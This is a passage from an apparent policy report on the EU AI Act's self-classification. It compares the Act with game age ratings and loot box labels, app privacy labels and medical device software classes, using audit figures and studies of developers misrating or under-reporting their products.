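CVSS raters also have an advantage over people who classify AI systems. They can often test a flaw by carrying out the attack, but nobody can test by experiment whether a task is "preparatory". In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, the NVD and two software companies all said that an attacker needed no special privileges, but two analysts who had carried out the attack said that it needed high privileges.

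### Age ratings from developers' answers

Video game ratings are a closer parallel to self-classification of AI systems, since a stricter label can reduce the developer's sales. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) lets a developer complete one questionnaire and automatically receive age ratings for many countries. Google Play uses the system, but Apple has its own. The questionnaire also produces a warning label for loot boxes, which are purchases with a random reward.

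*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) sampled 100 popular Google Play games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. In January 2023, 71 of them did not carry the label. Xiao played each of the 71 for up to an hour and found loot boxes in every one.

The 71 unlabelled games do not represent 71 false answers, because some developers may never have seen the question. The IARC replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier did not need it. Xiao then found 11 more unlabelled games released after that date, 10 of which soon received the label, but the IARC said developers had submitted many of them before the change. Outsiders cannot check this because the submission dates are not public.

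The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market will create a similar difficulty. A system may be missing from the EU database because it is old, low-risk or misclassified by its provider. Xiao points out that all the unlabelled games had received software updates since February 2022, and that the IARC could have used those updates to make developers answer the new question.

For physical games, staff at the North American and European rating bodies review the developer's answers along with the game or a video of it. After excluding games rated before the label existed and a few other special cases, Xiao had 31 games that at least one body should have labelled. Both bodies had labelled 26 of them (84 percent). This rate looks much better than Google Play's, but the samples differ, and the count leaves out any game that both bodies missed.

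Human review also failed for *Genshin Impact*, one of the highest-earning games in the world, which sells characters through a loot box central to the game. The developer did not declare the loot box to the North American rating body, whose reviewers did not notice it, and the game went without the label there for more than two years.

### What official checks found

Australia's Classification Board publishes the results of its checks on automated ratings. Its figures for 2024–25 include the IARC questionnaire and the tools that Netflix and Amazon use for films and series:

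| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Replaced | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The Board and its delegates replaced 83 percent of the IARC decisions they checked. In nearly half of these cases they changed only the consumer advice, so the age rating itself was wrong in 47 percent of the checks. They checked just over 1 percent of a year's decisions and deliberately chose risky content, such as shooting games, gore and simulated gambling, so the error rate among the other decisions could be far lower.

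When the Board changed IARC ratings, it raised about six for every one it lowered. Developers may have understated their content to reach younger players. But the choice of which games to check also affects this ratio, because someone who checks violent games will rarely find one rated too strictly. Netflix's few errors tended to be ratings that were too strict.

Targeted checks like these correct many ratings for little effort, but only a random sample could show how accurate the questionnaire is.

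In Australia, many popular mobile games were misrated even though the legal rule was clear. Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in video games* states that games with paid loot boxes have needed a rating of at least M (not recommended for children under 15) since September 2024, and that games with simulated gambling need an adults-only rating. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reports that a year later, 20 percent of the top 100 games on Apple's store and 48 percent of those on Google Play had the wrong rating.

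*Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*, the researchers' own article in Pearls and Irritations, explains that the rule covers only games released since then, or updated to add or change loot boxes. Some older games may therefore lawfully carry an outdated rating. For the others, the incentive to comply is weak because the maximum penalty is about $6,000, which a game earning $1 million a day makes in less than nine minutes.

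The University of Sydney team also compared the age ratings that companies stated in different places. Among the 31 highest-earning mobile games, only one had the same rating in both app stores, its privacy policy and its terms of service. This check needs no access to the software. An AI authority could similarly compare a provider's database entry with its adverts and help pages.

### Corrections after complaints

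Xiao reported 84 unlabelled games on Google Play to the IARC, which agreed that 79 needed the label and added it within weeks. However, the corrections did not extend to similar cases. *Castle Clash* had 15 entries in the store, and the IARC labelled only the English version that Xiao had reported.

The results were much worse on Apple's store in the United Kingdom, where the industry had promised to regulate itself. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games before and after the rules took effect in July 2024. Only 23.5 percent of those with loot boxes disclosed them. Xiao and Lund gave their evidence to Apple and to the trade body, which had no power to enforce its own rules, but every game that had broken the rules in the first round was still breaking them months later.

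Complaints also depend on people noticing the problem. Anyone can download a game and look for loot boxes, yet the North American rating body told Xiao that it had never received a complaint about a missing label. Problems with an employer's ranking software are harder to notice, because rejected job applicants can't download it to check. However, businesses that buy such software can demand documents from the provider, and the AI Act's fines are much larger than the Australian penalty.

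### Privacy labels on apps

Apple requires app developers to state what personal data their apps collect and why. Developers fill in these privacy labels themselves, and they have a reason to leave things out. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study that found lower demand for apps whose labels disclose sensitive data. It also cites a 66-week study of the labels, which concluded that developers probably under-reported their data collection when they had to provide a label to update an app.

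*Lalaine* (2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps actually sent. It documents the mismatches and analyses their causes. *Honesty is the Best Policy* compares labels with the apps' privacy policies, for about a hundred times as many apps. That method takes less work, but it compares two statements by the developer, and both can be wrong in the same way.

Auditors could test some AI Act answers in the same way. With access to the shift-planning software, they could check whether it reads attendance records instead of relying on the brochure. But data flows would not show whether a manager follows the software's ranking without thinking, or whether a customer uses a document search tool to choose between job applicants.

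### Medical software and Rule 11

The EU's rules for medical devices are the closest in form to the AI Act, with detailed legal criteria and duties that increase with the class. *Medical Device Apps* explains that manufacturers of Class I devices declare conformity themselves, while manufacturers of Class IIa, IIb or III devices must apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

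Rule 11 of the regulation determines the class of most medical software:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring bodily processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs, where a change could mean immediate danger | IIb |
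| All other software | I |

*Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* notes that a medical device's class depends on the manufacturer's intended use, not on the technology. The AI Act takes the same approach, and the wording of the device rules leaves similar gaps. For example, an app that helps a doctor decide whether to remove a mole could fall into Class IIb, because an unnecessary removal is surgery, or Class III, because a missed melanoma can kill.

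Software that treats patients directly, for example with a course of exercises for insomnia, causes a different problem. *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context* points out that Rule 11 mentions information for decisions and monitoring but not therapy itself. Read literally, the rule puts such software in Class I as "all other software", where no notified body examines it.

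Some manufacturers may avoid the classes altogether. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* describes how small firms might present a product as a wellness app to escape scrutiny, since the stated purpose matters more than the actual use. The study also mentions uncertainty about the correct class, but treats it as a one-time problem that manufacturers can solve by studying the rules closely and taking advice.

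Outside review should catch some of these errors, but there seem to be no published figures on how often manufacturers and notified bodies disagree about a software class. Such figures would also leave out the worst cases, because notified bodies review only products whose manufacturers have already accepted Class IIa or higher. A notified body can move a product from IIa to IIb, but national authorities have to find software wrongly placed in Class I.

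A proposed reform would make Class I the default for medical software and assign higher classes when its output informs or drives treatment in more serious situations. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that little software would stay in Class I under the proposed wording. It warns that the vague distinction between "informing" and "driving" would now help separate Class I from the higher classes, where a mistake is more dangerous. The reform would partly address this by writing into law the Helsinki procedure, through which national authorities consult each other on doubtful classifications.

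AI software enters the AI Act's high-risk tier through Annex I only if product law requires outside assessment, which ordinary Class I software does not need. A manufacturer that wrongly chooses Class I for a diagnostic program would therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk duties that apply through Annex I.
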